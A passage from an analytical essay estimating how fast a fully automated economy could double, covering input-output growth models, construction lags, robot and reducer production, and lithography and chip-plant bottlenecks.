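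Overlap also makes mistakes more expensive. Suppose a serious fault in the first product comes to light only when it reaches volume production, and work on the second industry has to start again. The interval between the two is then seven months instead of three. If this happens with probability q, the average interval is

3 · (1 − q) + 7 · q = 3 + 4q months

The average stays at four months only if no more than a quarter of prototypes cause errors this serious in the work that builds on them. Most faults are smaller. When a chip needs a second version, for example, that version often behaves enough like the first for engineers to continue their work. But by the time a fault appears, the second industry already has a half-built plant and the third has begun experiments with the second's prototypes, so a single fault could waste all of this work.

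Engineers can reduce the risk by leaving room for error. The B Reactor at Hanford lost power within hours of its first start because the reaction produced a form of xenon that absorbed too many neutrons. DuPont's engineers had built it with 2,004 fuel channels instead of the 1,500 in the physicists' design, and fuel in the extra channels made up for the loss. The extra channels took time and money to build, but without them the reactor would probably have needed a major rebuild.

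## Calculating how fast automated industry could reproduce itself

If robots did all the work and their owners reinvested all the output, American industry could double in about nine to 14 months using 2017 production methods. Cheaper equipment and older, simpler methods might cut this to between four and eight months. These estimates describe how quickly an economy could make more of the goods it already makes. A new industry in such an economy would have plenty of ordinary equipment, but it would still have to wait for its own plant to be built, and output can double several times in the time it takes to build one.

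### Two quick estimates

In 2025, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought made two rough estimates of how quickly robots could multiply with today's physical technology if AI could control them as well as people control their own bodies. For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

One estimate treats manufacturing as a factory that makes more factories. A factory with $1 billion of buildings and machines that turns out $1 billion of new buildings and machines a year can replace itself in a year. If it turns out half as much, it needs two years. Davidson and Hadshar write that American manufacturing produced $2.6 billion of value in 2022 with $5.4 billion of physical capital. They must mean trillions, since $5.4 billion wouldn't pay for one advanced chip plant, and Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) puts the private plant and equipment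 of the whole US economy at about $27 trillion. The slip doesn't affect the answer, because only the ratio counts:

5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

(Their summary table also has the fraction upside down, with value added on top, but they use it the right way up in the text.)

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year doubling time. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which lengthens it a little. The ratio also leaves out human labour, which makes up very roughly half the cost of new capital. But robots would cost less than people and could run the factories day and night, and Davidson and Hadshar think this more than makes up for the missing labour cost. Finally, they suppose that very capable AI managers could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. This gives a year or less, but almost all of the reduction comes from the assumption about AI managers, which is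 a guess.

The ratio of 2.1 years is also a payback time, which is not quite the same as a doubling time. New factories can start making more factories before the payback period ends, so growth compounds and capital doubles in about 17 months. But capital also wears out. If 8% of it needed replacing each year, doubling would take about 21 months, which is fairly close to 2.1 years because the effects of compounding and wear roughly cancel.

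The other estimate is of how soon a humanoid robot could earn the cost of another one. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that a robot works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour, so its work is worth six times as much, or $240,000 a year. If a robot costs $100,000, it earns enough to buy another in five months.

They consider five months too short, mainly because of the factories. The price of a robot today includes only a small charge for the factory that made it, since the maker spreads the cost of the building and machines over perhaps ten years. A robot population that doubled every year would need a second factory within a year, so it would have to pay that charge ten times as fast. If f is the factory's share of a robot's present cost and T is the doubling time in years, this gives (in thousands of dollars)

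240 · T = 100 · (1 − f) + 100 · f · (10/T)

The left side is what a robot earns in one doubling time, and the right side is what a new robot and its share of new factories cost. If f is zero, T is the original five months. If f is 20%, T is about 13 months, and if the factory accounted for the whole cost, T would be two years. Davidson and Hadshar first estimate one to two years, partly because building factories in weeks would be very expensive. They then halve this estimate, assuming that half of a robot's cost today pays for human thinking that AI would do almost for free.

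Both methods give a doubling time of about a year or less, and Davidson and Hadshar trust the factory estimate more. But at the end of their appendix they put initial doubling times "on the order of a few years", which is longer than either estimate.

A robot's payback time is an especially poor guide to how fast a whole economy can grow. Binder assumes a cheaper robot, at $30,000, that replaces labour worth $30 an hour around the clock and so pays for itself in six weeks. He finds that an economy full of such robots would still take about a year to double, because nobody can build more robots with the earnings unless steelworks, power stations and machine shops grow as well. Estimating the economy's growth rate therefore requires a record of what each industry needs from the others.

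### An economy of steel and machines

The economist Wassily Leontief developed such a record, the input-output table, in the 1930s. It lists what each industry buys from every other industry for each dollar of goods it makes. Binder reports that in 1945 Leontief used his tables to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and that his prediction was correct to within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could prepare for another war.

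A small example shows how to calculate a growth rate from a table. Suppose an economy makes only steel and machines, and the machines run without workers. A machine in a steelworks makes 10 tonnes of steel a year. A machine in a workshop uses 5 tonnes of steel a year to make one new machine. Each year, a tenth of all machines wear out.

If the economy has 300 machines, the best arrangement is to put 100 in steelworks and 200 in workshops. The steelworks then make 1,000 tonnes of steel a year, exactly what the workshops need to make 200 machines. Thirty of these replace worn-out machines, and the other 170 add to the stock, which is growing at a rate of 170/300, or 0.57 a year.

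New machines start working as soon as the workshops finish them, so growth compounds continuously. The doubling time is therefore 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the growth rate. At 0.57 a year, that is about 15 months. A rate of 0.69 a year would double the industry every year.

Any other arrangement grows more slowly. With only 50 machines in steelworks, the workshops would get enough steel for 100 machines a year, and many workshops would stand idle. A real economy starts with its machines in the wrong places for fast growth, so it would need time to reach its maximum growth rate.

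The same calculation works for any number of industries:

x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x

Here x is the list of what each industry makes in a year. A·x is what industries use up in production, such as the steel in the machines. D·x replaces worn-out capital. B·x is the capital that the industries need to produce at that level, so g·B·x is the new capital they need each year to grow at the rate g. The equation says that output must cover all three uses and that nobody consumes anything. In the example it becomes one line for steel and another for machines:

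steel = 5 · machines

machines = (0.1 + g) · (steel/10 + machines)

Substituting the line for steel into the line for machines gives 1 = (0.1 + g) · 1.5, so g is 0.57, as before. With hundreds of industries, a computer finds the self-reproduction rate, which is the highest g for which every line balances, along with the mix of industries that achieves it.

The example also shows that one improvement may achieve little. If steel were free, all 300 machines could work in the workshops, which would raise the growth rate to 0.9 a year and cut the doubling time from 15 months to nine. No advance in steelmaking could do more than that, because each machine would still take a year of machine time to build.

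Economists have run this calculation on American data for decades. *Computation of Expansion Rates for the Generalized von Neumann Model* (Hamburger, Thompson and Weil, 1966) condensed the US tables for 1919, 1929, 1939 and 1947 into nine industries and gave a method of searching for the growth rate. It also described two problems that still matter.

Their first concern was that the tables record dollars, while the method needs physical quantities. This can cause errors when the tables group different goods together. If forklifts and precision lathes both count as machinery, the calculation treats a dollar of one as interchangeable with a dollar of the other, and won't reveal a shortage of lathes. Price changes alone don't affect the result. If steel became twice as expensive, the table would show twice as many dollars of steel in each machine, but also twice as many dollars of steel from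 each steelworks, so the growth rate would stay the same.

The other problem is what Hamburger and colleagues call the "rabbit rate". If the economy could also produce rabbits using only other rabbits, a search for the highest growth rate would return the speed at which rabbits breed, not how fast steel production could grow. The remedy is to require a minimum output of other goods. Binder's result doesn't appear to have this flaw, since construction and machinery make up more than a third of output in his fastest-growing economy, followed by metals, vehicles and electronics.

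### Four hundred industries

Binder starts with the 402 industries in the US government's tables for 2017 and keeps the 398 for which the government tracks both the industry and its product. He then adds a robot industry and a computing industry. Other government data show how much equipment and how many buildings each industry owns and how fast they wear out. Businesses also depend on public roads, water systems and power plants, so he adds about $7 trillion for these, which brings the total to about $34 trillion.

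The data on capital are much less detailed than the data on purchases. They cover only about 70 broad industries, and each detailed industry gets the average of its group. In the calculation, a maker of advanced chips therefore needs no more capital per dollar of output than the rest of the electronics industry, although its plants are among the most expensive in the world. This matters little for the average growth rate if chips are a small part of the economy, but it matters more if all other industries have to wait for chips before they can grow.

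The growth rate depends heavily on how many hours a week the plants run. With free labour and plants running as they do now, the economy could grow at 0.61 a year. If every plant were staffed around the clock, as in a wartime emergency, with ordinary stops for repairs and tool changes, the rate would be 0.85. If every plant ran nonstop, 168 hours a week, it would be 1.38. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between these last two cases, because robots could change tools and make repairs faster than people, though not instantly.

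The 168-hour figure is probably too generous, even as an ideal. The government's survey of plant hours covers only factories, so for mining, which here includes oil and gas wells, Binder uses the average working week of 46 hours. But many wells and mines already run day and night with several crews, so they have much less spare time than a 46-hour week implies. Machines that run longer may also wear out sooner. Binder estimates that if wear rose in line with output, the growth rate would fall by 0.025 at emergency staffing and 0.09 at 168 hours, which is a small effect.

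Including the cost of robots and computers lowers the growth rate at emergency staffing from 0.85 to 0.79. Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot body working nearly all the time replaces about four full-time workers, who each cost $70,000 a year. Servers in a data centre control the robots. A server with eight AI chips costs about $275,000, or $425,000 with its share of the building, cooling and power supply, and Binder assumes that it can do the mental work of 130 workers.

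The number of workers per server is the least certain part of the calculation, because it depends on how much computing a human brain does, and plausible estimates of that span a factor of 10,000. Binder also calculates growth if robots and computing both cost ten times as much. In his table, the growth rate at emergency staffing drops from 0.79 to 0.46 per year, and the doubling time rises from 10.5 months to 18. This is a large effect, although he writes in his August article that such an increase wouldn't affect growth significantly. Still, 18 months is a very short time for an economy to double, and the cost of running an AI model of a given ability has been falling fast.

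In an economy growing at its maximum rate, construction would rise from today's 4.7% of output to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. Robots would account for only 1.4% and data centres for 0.5%. Most of the machine economy's effort would go into buildings, metal and machine tools, so the economy would take longer than six weeks to double even if a robot paid for itself in that time.

Results for other rich countries are similar. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 countries, using simpler data that divide each economy into 45 industries. Germany had the lowest rate at 0.39, and France had 0.68. Ireland and Britain had higher rates, but Binder sets both aside because of faults in the data. The United States had 0.54, a little less than the 0.61 from the detailed tables. The comparison leaves out China, which has the world's largest manufacturing sector and would probably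 build many of the robots.

### How construction lags slow growth

So far, every new machine and building has gone to work the moment it was finished, and the materials in it have never had to wait. In reality a steel beam may spend months on a building site before the factory around it makes anything. To see what this costs, take an economy with a single good that serves as its own capital. K is the amount of capital, and each unit of capital makes k new units a year. Without a delay, capital grows at the rate

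dK/dt = k · K(t)

and g equals k. Now suppose that everything the economy makes has to wait for a time T, the construction lag, before it can produce anything. The capital that starts work today comes from the output of a time T ago, when the economy was smaller:

dK/dt = k · K(t − T)

If capital grows steadily, K(t) is proportional to e^(gt). Putting this into the equation gives g · e^(gt) = k · e^(g(t − T)), and dividing both sides by e^(g(t − T)) leaves

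g · e^(gT) = k

The factor e^(gT) is how much the economy grows during one construction lag. Faster growth means that each month of waiting forgoes more capital, because the materials tied up in an unfinished plant could have become several times as much capital elsewhere.

| New capital per unit of capital each year (k) | Doubling time with no lag | With a 3-month lag | With a 6-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
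| 1 | 8.3 months | 10.2 months | 11.8 months |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 5.9 months | 7.3 months |
| 10 | 25 days | 2.2 months | 3.1 months |
| 100 | 2.5 days | 0.9 months | 1.5 months |

The lag makes only a moderate difference when capital reproduces slowly, but it accounts for most of the doubling time when capital reproduces quickly. With a six-month lag, raising k from 2 to 10 makes the machines five times as productive, but the doubling time only falls from 7.3 months to 3.1. Beyond that point, halving the lag shortens the doubling time more than doubling the machines' productivity does.

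The doubling time can be shorter than the lag. With k at 10, the economy doubles every 3.1 months although no plant takes less than six months to build. This is possible because builders start far more plants each month than they did the month before. But three plants take at least 18 months to build if each needs equipment that only the previous one can make. In that time the economy doubles almost six times and becomes more than 50 times as large. Similarly, Nvidia releases new chips every year although each one takes three years to develop.

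Binder's full calculation uses one lag for buildings and another for everything else. Materials arrive at a building site gradually, the last of them shortly before the building is finished, so he estimates that the average wait is about half the construction time. In his summary, he assumes an average lag of six months for buildings, which corresponds to about a year of construction, and one month for equipment. Robots might well build faster than that, but his simple version doesn't separately account for ramp-up, which can add months even after a plant is complete.

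Even very slow construction wouldn't stop growth, because buildings make up only about half of the capital in a fast-growing economy and most ordinary machines arrive within weeks. In Binder's model, a two-year delay for all buildings and no delay for equipment reduces the growth rate at emergency staffing from 0.79 to 0.49 a year, at which the economy doubles every 17 months.

The table gives the doubling times from Binder's revised figures of May 2026. Each row includes the costs in the rows above it.

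| Costs included | Plants run as they do now | Emergency staffing | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 13.6 months | 9.8 months | 6.0 months |
| Robots and computing | 14.9 months | 10.5 months | 6.6 months |
| Dearer mining and fuel | 16.3 months | 11.9 months | 6.9 months |
| Construction lags | 18.5 months | 14.1 months | 8.8 months |

For the row on mining and fuel, Binder doubles the capital that mines and wells need, because a larger economy has to use poorer deposits. The last row shows his result for an automated economy, a doubling time of between 9 and 14 months. The economy would take longer to double if it gave up fossil fuels at today's costs, or if its owners consumed much of its output. Binder's August article puts the doubling time at 20 months if the owners reinvested only half of the output.

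Fourteen months looks like the most realistic figure in the table for an economy that has just finished automating. It is based on the hours factory managers say their plants could run in an emergency, whereas the nine-month figure is based on machines that never stop. It is also close to Davidson and Hadshar's ratio before they allow for better management, though this is weak confirmation because both estimates use government data on the same capital.

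### Cheaper equipment and older methods

Companies chose the production methods used in 2017 because human workers were expensive and borrowing was cheap. An automated economy would instead have plenty of labour and too little capital. Binder argues that switching to methods that use more labour and less capital would make growth considerably faster, even without new inventions. In later calculations, he puts the growth rate at between 1 and 2 a year, which means doubling every four to eight months.

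Some of the savings come from removing things only people need, such as offices, canteens, car parks, payroll departments and drivers' cabs. Taking these out of the tables raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 a year, with emergency staffing and with construction at the fastest speeds companies have achieved so far. Binder is most confident about this change, and the reasoning seems sound.

Better management adds only a little. In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant near the top produces about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant. But much of the gap comes from location, pricing and errors in the data, and Binder assumes that AI could close about a third of it.

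Cheaper, shorter-lived equipment could speed up reproduction further. At an interest rate of 5%, it makes sense to build a machine that lasts 30 years. But in an economy that doubles every year, the machine would be a negligible part of the total for almost all of that time, so a flimsier one that ties up less steel is the better choice. Binder's limits on how flimsy equipment can be and still work come from the AI model Claude, which estimated how far engineers could cut the cost of each type. No measurements support these limits, so this is among the weakest of the adjustments.

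The adjustment for cheap labour is about as weak. Robots and computing would do a worker's job for roughly 8% of the present wage, so companies could use many more "workers" and fewer specialised machines. How far they could go depends on how easily each industry can replace capital with labour, which economists have measured by watching how firms respond to modest wage changes. Binder has to apply their results to a fall of more than 90%, and he warns readers not to take the numbers too seriously.

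He therefore also looked at what factories did when labour was cheaper. His American input-output tables go back to 1947, and the growth rate they imply if labour is free has more than halved since then. Over that time, companies replaced workers with machinery, which raised output per worker but also increased the capital needed to make each tonne of steel. A 1947 steel mill with 50 workers and simple machines may suit a robot economy better than a modern one with five workers and far more equipment.

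Binder found 97 industries whose products are similar enough to compare across the years. For each one, a computer picked the cheapest method from the tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. A factory that uses 1972 methods must also use buildings, law firms and everything else from 1972, except robots and computers, which can come from 2017.

| Methods, with emergency staffing and fast construction | Growth rate a year | Doubling time |
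|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12.2 months |
| 2017 methods without facilities for people | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| The same, with better management, cheaper equipment and more robot labour | 1.28 to 1.41 | 5.9 to 6.5 months |
| Older methods for goods measured in physical units, without facilities for people | 1.12 | 7.4 months |
| Older methods for all 97 industries, with better management and cheaper equipment | 1.69 to 1.84 | 4.5 to 4.9 months |

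The 7.4-month figure has the best support of the faster ones. It relies on goods such as aluminium and electricity, which can be compared in tonnes or kilowatt-hours, and on removing facilities for people. The figures below five months depend on comparing machinery from different decades by inflation-adjusted price, which is a doubtful way to tell whether a 1987 machine could do the job of a 2017 one. They also depend on Claude's estimates for cheaper equipment. None of the figures in the table includes the higher cost of mining, which would raise them somewhat.

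Older methods would also help new industries less than they help the economy as a whole. Steel from a 1947 mill is fine for the frame of a factory, but a new kind of lithography machine or battery would probably need purer materials and more precise tools than 1947 factories could make. These would still have to come from modern, capital-heavy plants.

### More of the same goods

All of these results assume that machines can do every job in the industries that reproduce the economy, which are mainly mining, energy, construction and manufacturing. The results do not depend on whether AI can replace doctors or babysitters, but they do require robots that can repair a furnace or wire a building. Binder says that current AI systems are not close to doing all the work that people do.

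Binder asks what would happen if production were fully automated, so his answer isn't a forecast that it will be. In a note introducing an Effective Altruism Forum repost of *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, the reposter wrote that his work shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is. Economists using more abstract models support the conditional claim. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can copy themselves, would greatly raise growth by itself. Automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough alone.

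The calculation also leaves out new products, so three doublings in a year wouldn't mean three new industries. It starts with a fixed list of industries, each with a fixed recipe. Before anyone could add a new industry to the table, somebody would have to discover its recipe through research and tests.

Fast growth would still help new industries in one way, by increasing the supply of ordinary equipment. Once its industries were in the right proportions, an economy with $34 trillion of capital that grew at 0.59 a year would add capital at a rate of about $20 trillion a year. A $2 billion plant for a new product would take a ten-thousandth of that. Thousands of such projects could go ahead at the same time, which makes it much more believable that many industries could start in the same year.

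Capacity on this scale helps much less when industries depend on one another. A single $2 billion plant is affordable even in today's economy, and the main constraint is the time needed to design, build and test it and to get special machines. If every plant took six months, each unit of capital would have to produce almost six new units a year for the whole economy to double every four months. That is several times as many as in Binder's calculations. Even then, three plants that each needed the products of the one before would take a year and a half.

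## Starting from today's robots, chip plants and power supply

If machines could do every job tomorrow, the United States would need about four years to double its electricity output, though the next doubling might take only two. The country makes too few of the machines that build other machines. Output of humanoid robots could rise from thousands a year to millions in about the same time if suppliers can make enough precision gears. Making advanced chips requires lithography machines that usually take more than a year to arrive. Forecasts of when robots could do without human workers differ by decades.

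### Building the machines that build machines

The fastest-growing economy in Binder's calculations makes far more machinery and raw metal than the United States does today. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts raw metal at about 7% of that economy's output, compared with 0.6% in the United States now. According to Binder, Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. That makes sense today because extra factories would have no workers. If robots could staff them, the shortage would be of lathes, presses and cranes, which factories also need to make more of these machines.

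Binder first works out the delay in a simplified economy. Each year investors put a fraction s of national output Y into a separate sector run by robots, which also reinvests everything it makes. If K is the sector's capital and g is its self-reproduction rate, then

dK/dt = g·K + s·Y

Starting from nothing, the sector's capital after t years is

K = (s·Y/g) · (e^(gt) − 1)

Suppose a dollar of yearly output needs v dollars of capital. The new sector then produces as much as the old economy when K reaches v·Y, which happens after

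t = (1/g) · ln(1 + g·v/s)

With g at 0.6 a year and v at 3, investing 13% of output, roughly the share the United States now spends on buildings, equipment and housing, gives a doubling in 4.5 years. Investing only 0.1% gives a doubling in 12.5 years. (Binder's figures are about five and about 12 years.) Cutting investment by a factor of 130 delays the doubling by only eight years because the sector grows mostly from its own output. Even a fairly small group of investors could therefore start an industrial explosion if they were patient.

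This version assumes that money can immediately buy whatever the new sector needs. Binder drops that assumption in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He divides the economy into 71 industries, each limited by its existing plant, and a computer searches for the quickest route to the fastest-growing mix. Consumption and foreign trade stay exactly as they are today. Over a long enough period, whichever goods the planner wants in the end, the best plan is to build up the fastest-growing industries first and switch to the desired goods near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because on a long journey a driver saves time by going out of the way to reach the motorway.

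Machinery and metals double within months in this model because they start so small. Electricity and other utilities grow the slowest of the essential industries, since they are already large and need a lot of capital to expand. Binder treats them as the best single measure of the economy's size because all production needs energy.

| How long plants run | First doubling of utilities | Second doubling | Third doubling |
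|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 4.3 years | 1.9 years | 1.5 years |
| Day and night | 2.4 years | 1.4 years | 1.1 years |

These times account for the cost of robots and computing, but they assume that new plants start work at once and that people never consume more than they do now. The next table relaxes both assumptions for plants that run day and night.

| Share of output invested | Construction lag | First doubling | Second doubling |
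|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 50% | Half a year | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 50% | One year | 5.8 years | 2.6 years |
| 30% | Half a year | 5.3 years | 3.2 years |
| 30% | One year | 6.7 years | More than 3.3 years |

Binder's summary, about four years and then two, is close to the second row. Investing more than about 70% of output wouldn't help, because the industries that make capital goods couldn't expand any faster. Stripping existing buildings and equipment for parts would save a few months at most. The country has about $50 trillion of such assets, but much of that is housing, which would be little help in building factories, and people are using most of the rest.

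The model's planner knows in advance which industries will run short. Real investors would have to find out from rising prices, and some would build the wrong plants. Binder also assumes robots can do all the work from the first day, so a slower introduction would add to the four years. On the other hand, he ignores plants already under construction at the start, and an economy about to become fully automated would probably already have begun making more machinery. China might also start faster than the United States, because manufacturing is a much larger part of its economy.

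A single new industry wouldn't have to wait for the supply of robots, chips and power to grow, because it could outbid other buyers for the machine tools it needed. But thousands of industries couldn't all do so at once. Binder expects investors to compete for machinery and construction workers at first, which would make physical goods more expensive before they became cheaper. This start-up period therefore matters more to the claim that many industries could open in the same year than to the claim that they could open one after another.

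### People directed by AI

AI could get more physical work done before better robots are ready by directing human workers. Forethought's Davidson and Hadshar expect this to be the opening phase, with AI guiding workers much as it does through headsets in Shulman's account. Workers would wear cameras and microphones so that an AI system could follow each task and give advice in real time. The system could use the same recordings to reorganise whole factories and keep large projects on schedule.

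Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this phase could raise physical output about tenfold. They assume workers become twice as productive, firms become three times as productive through better organisation, and twice as many people do manual work. Multiplying the three gives 12, which they round down.

For the first factor, they cite studies of how much workers in the same job differ. In one set of mostly manual jobs, a worker one standard deviation above the average produced 1.2 times as much as the average. At three standard deviations, the figure would be 1.6, or 1.9 in a similar study. But if output follows a bell curve, only about one worker in 740 is at least that far above the average. AI would have to bring the typical worker up to that level. Its advice can prevent mistakes and wasted movement, but it can't supply strength or years of practice. Faster workers on a car assembly line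 would also still have to wait for the next car.

The second factor comes from differences between firms. A firm two standard deviations above the average is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive, depending on the study. Some of that lead comes from better equipment, which is why Davidson and Hadshar use two standard deviations instead of three. Even so, their factor of three is far higher than the small gain Binder expects from better management. The first two factors also overlap, because good workers are one reason some firms do better than others.

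Doubling the number of manual workers looks feasible, since AI would leave many office workers without a job. But the new workers would need tools. A factory can use twice as many people only if it gets more machines or runs its existing ones for longer.

Binder's growth rates allow a rough estimate of how much more existing machines could produce if they ran for longer hours. In his model, the growth rate plus the rate at which capital wears out rises in proportion to each machine's output. If 8% of capital wears out each year, emergency staffing would raise that output by about 35%, and running every plant nonstop would roughly double it. Any further gain would have to come from faster machines or less waste.

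A tenfold gain is therefore too high for an economy that still has today's equipment. A gain of 1.5 to 2 times is more plausible for factories. It could be larger on building sites, where people do much of the work with hand tools. Davidson and Hadshar themselves use a smaller factor when they estimate how fast robots could multiply, because a sixfold gain "seems aggressive given the difficulty of quickly making new factories".

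A smaller gain could still matter a lot at the start. In Binder's model, running plants day and night cuts the time utilities take to first double from 4.3 years to 2.4, not counting construction delays. While robots are still scarce, people directed by AI could work some of the night shifts.

### How many robots factories make now

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated world output for the research group Epoch AI.

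| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | About 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | About 16 million | 2.7 years |

The six-month doubling time for humanoids is the fastest in the table and the least reliable. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Most buyers also want humanoids for research or publicity, since the robots can't yet do much useful work. A commenter on the essay *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* cites the *Financial Times* as reporting that buyers in China account for about 85% of humanoid sales, and that about three-quarters of Chinese demand comes from education and research. Some of these buyers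 are government-backed training centres, which sell the data they collect back to the robot makers.

If humanoid robot output kept doubling every six months, it would pass 100,000 a year, the volume a new industry needs to reach, around the end of 2026. Denain and Rivière expect growth to slow, and assume production reaches about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. Four-legged robots are a better guide to how the market for a useful robot can develop, because companies buy them for inspection and security. Chinese makers charge over 90% less for them than the American firm Boston Dynamics, and the cheapest now cost about $1,600.

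Robots already build other robots. Fanuc began running unmanned night shifts in the 1980s, and since 2001 its robots have assembled other Fanuc robots around the clock at a plant near Mount Fuji, according to IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025). World output of robot arms has nevertheless grown slowly. A plant that automates assembly still needs motors, gears and electronics from other factories. It also needs customers, and until recently most jobs were too varied for a robot arm that could not see or plan.

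### What a sudden demand for robots could achieve

Denain and Rivière estimated how quickly production could respond if robots suddenly became good enough to replace people in most manual work. They did this by looking at industries that had faced a similar shock. The table gives the factor by which output grew each year before and after the shock.

| Case | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
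| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| American and European shells, war in Ukraine | About 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |

They take speed-ups of 1.4 to 2.2 as the normal range. For four-legged robots, that would shorten the doubling time from ten months to between five and eight. Established types such as robot arms would double every 10 to 16 months. The range leaves out the largest speed-up, in rubber, and the smallest, in drones, but both are relevant. Rubber is the only case in which a country built an industry almost from nothing, which is close to the position of humanoids today, and drones are the only robots in the table.

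New production also has to wait for factories. Denain and Rivière allow six to nine months to build one in China and two years or more in most Western countries. In the West, converting an existing car plant is quicker than building a new factory. Ford took eight to ten months to convert a plant in Louisville, Kentucky, to electric vehicles.

Ten million humanoids a year would need about 110 million square feet of factory, roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building these would take about 40,000 workers, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000. Neither workforce is large for a big country. The floor space is less certain because the estimate relies on a target. The American company Agility now makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year but plans to make 10,000 in a 70,000-square-foot factory, and Denain and Rivière assume that it manages 6,000. Car plants produce about as many vehicles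 per square foot as the estimate assumes for humanoids, so the target is believable for a mature product.

Parts set a tighter limit. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful, but a humanoid also needs 20 to 40 precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Denain and Rivière's typical humanoid has six planetary reducers in joints that carry heavy loads, such as the thighs, and four cycloidal reducers in joints such as the elbows. The world makes about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers a year. That would be enough for 500,000 humanoids, about 30 times the output in 2025, but only if no other machines used these reducers. Better hands would need many more small reducers. Tesla's current humanoid has roughly 50 motorised joints in each hand, and if other makers copied this design, the number of reducers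 per robot could triple.

The shortage of reducers looks temporary. Their makers work to tolerances of micrometres, a thousand times coarser than chips require, and don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to quadruple by 2030 on current plans, and think a surge in demand could increase it 10- to 30-fold.

If the surge came at the end of 2027, they think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, and think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. They assume human managers and workers throughout. Robots that helped build factories would raise these figures, though probably only after the first few rounds of production.

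Binder considers this broadly consistent with his own model, which has more than 20 million robots about four years after full automation. That holds only for the higher estimates. If humanoid output grew steadily from 200,000 a year to 10 million in three years and stayed there for a fourth, the total would be about 28 million. If it reached only 3 million a year, the total would be about 8 million.

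### Lithography machines and chip plants

Reducers can become plentiful within a few years, but the equipment for advanced chips is much harder to make. ASML, the only maker of EUV lithography machines, ships a few dozen a year. Chip makers typically wait 12 to 18 months for delivery, then need months to install each machine and check that it works. Rapidus started its first wafers six months after its first EUV machine arrived.

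Suppose, in round numbers, that chip makers own 300 EUV machines and receive 60 more each year, so their stock grows by 20% a year. For the stock to double in a year, ASML, which makes the machines, would need to deliver 300, and its suppliers would need to make five times as many mirrors and lasers. These suppliers also use special equipment. If the mirror maker needed a year to expand, ASML another year to build machines with the extra mirrors, and chip plants a third to install them and reach a good yield, chip output would hardly rise for three years. In the meantime, chip makers could switch some of their machines from phone chips to AI chips.

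Workers are easier to supply than lithography machines, at least for routine work. Advanced plants already move and process wafers automatically, so technicians mostly maintain and repair the equipment. Basic training takes a couple of months, and full qualification takes up to two years.

Experience is harder to replace. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, and Ajeya Cotra of METR disagree about how much it matters. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks restarting production might take decades, because thousands of specialists know things nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular fault on a particular machine. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is valuable, and that a capable enough AI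 could also rediscover it by reading, experimenting and learning from its mistakes. Her reply is persuasive for knowledge that experts can demonstrate, but rediscovering the rest would take months and use up wafers.

In the comments on the first part of his series, Binder (writing as djbinder) discussed whether chips could hold back the whole economy. He distinguished between how fast an economy can grow starting from today's equipment and how fast it could grow with today's technology once it had the right mix of equipment. He doesn't see chips as the limit in the second case, because they need only a small part of the economy's capital and a larger chip industry can make up for long lead times.

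This is right for an economy that is already growing steadily. If output doubles every year and a lithography machine takes 18 months to deliver, ASML must begin work on about 2.8 times as many machines as its customers need today. Even a large expense for ASML would be small relative to the whole economy. At the start, however, nobody has ordered those extra machines, so more spending can remove the shortage only after a year or two, or longer if the suppliers have to expand first.

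Binder said his work on the transition also made him doubt that chips would be a bottleneck, but that he hadn't looked at this in detail. His tables might not show a chip bottleneck because they include chipmaking in a larger industry. This is especially a problem in the transition model, which lets extra capacity for making simple electronics substitute for an advanced chip plant.

The severity of the shortage would depend mainly on how much computing each robot needs. On Binder's central assumptions, 20 million robots would need about 600,000 servers, or 5 million AI chips. Nvidia and its rivals already sell millions of such chips. If replacing a person took a hundred times as much computing, which is plausible, the robots would need about 500 million chips, and lithography capacity would limit the number of robots for years. Binder accepts that costs 1,000 times higher could slow growth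 greatly, but expects AI to become more efficient before long.

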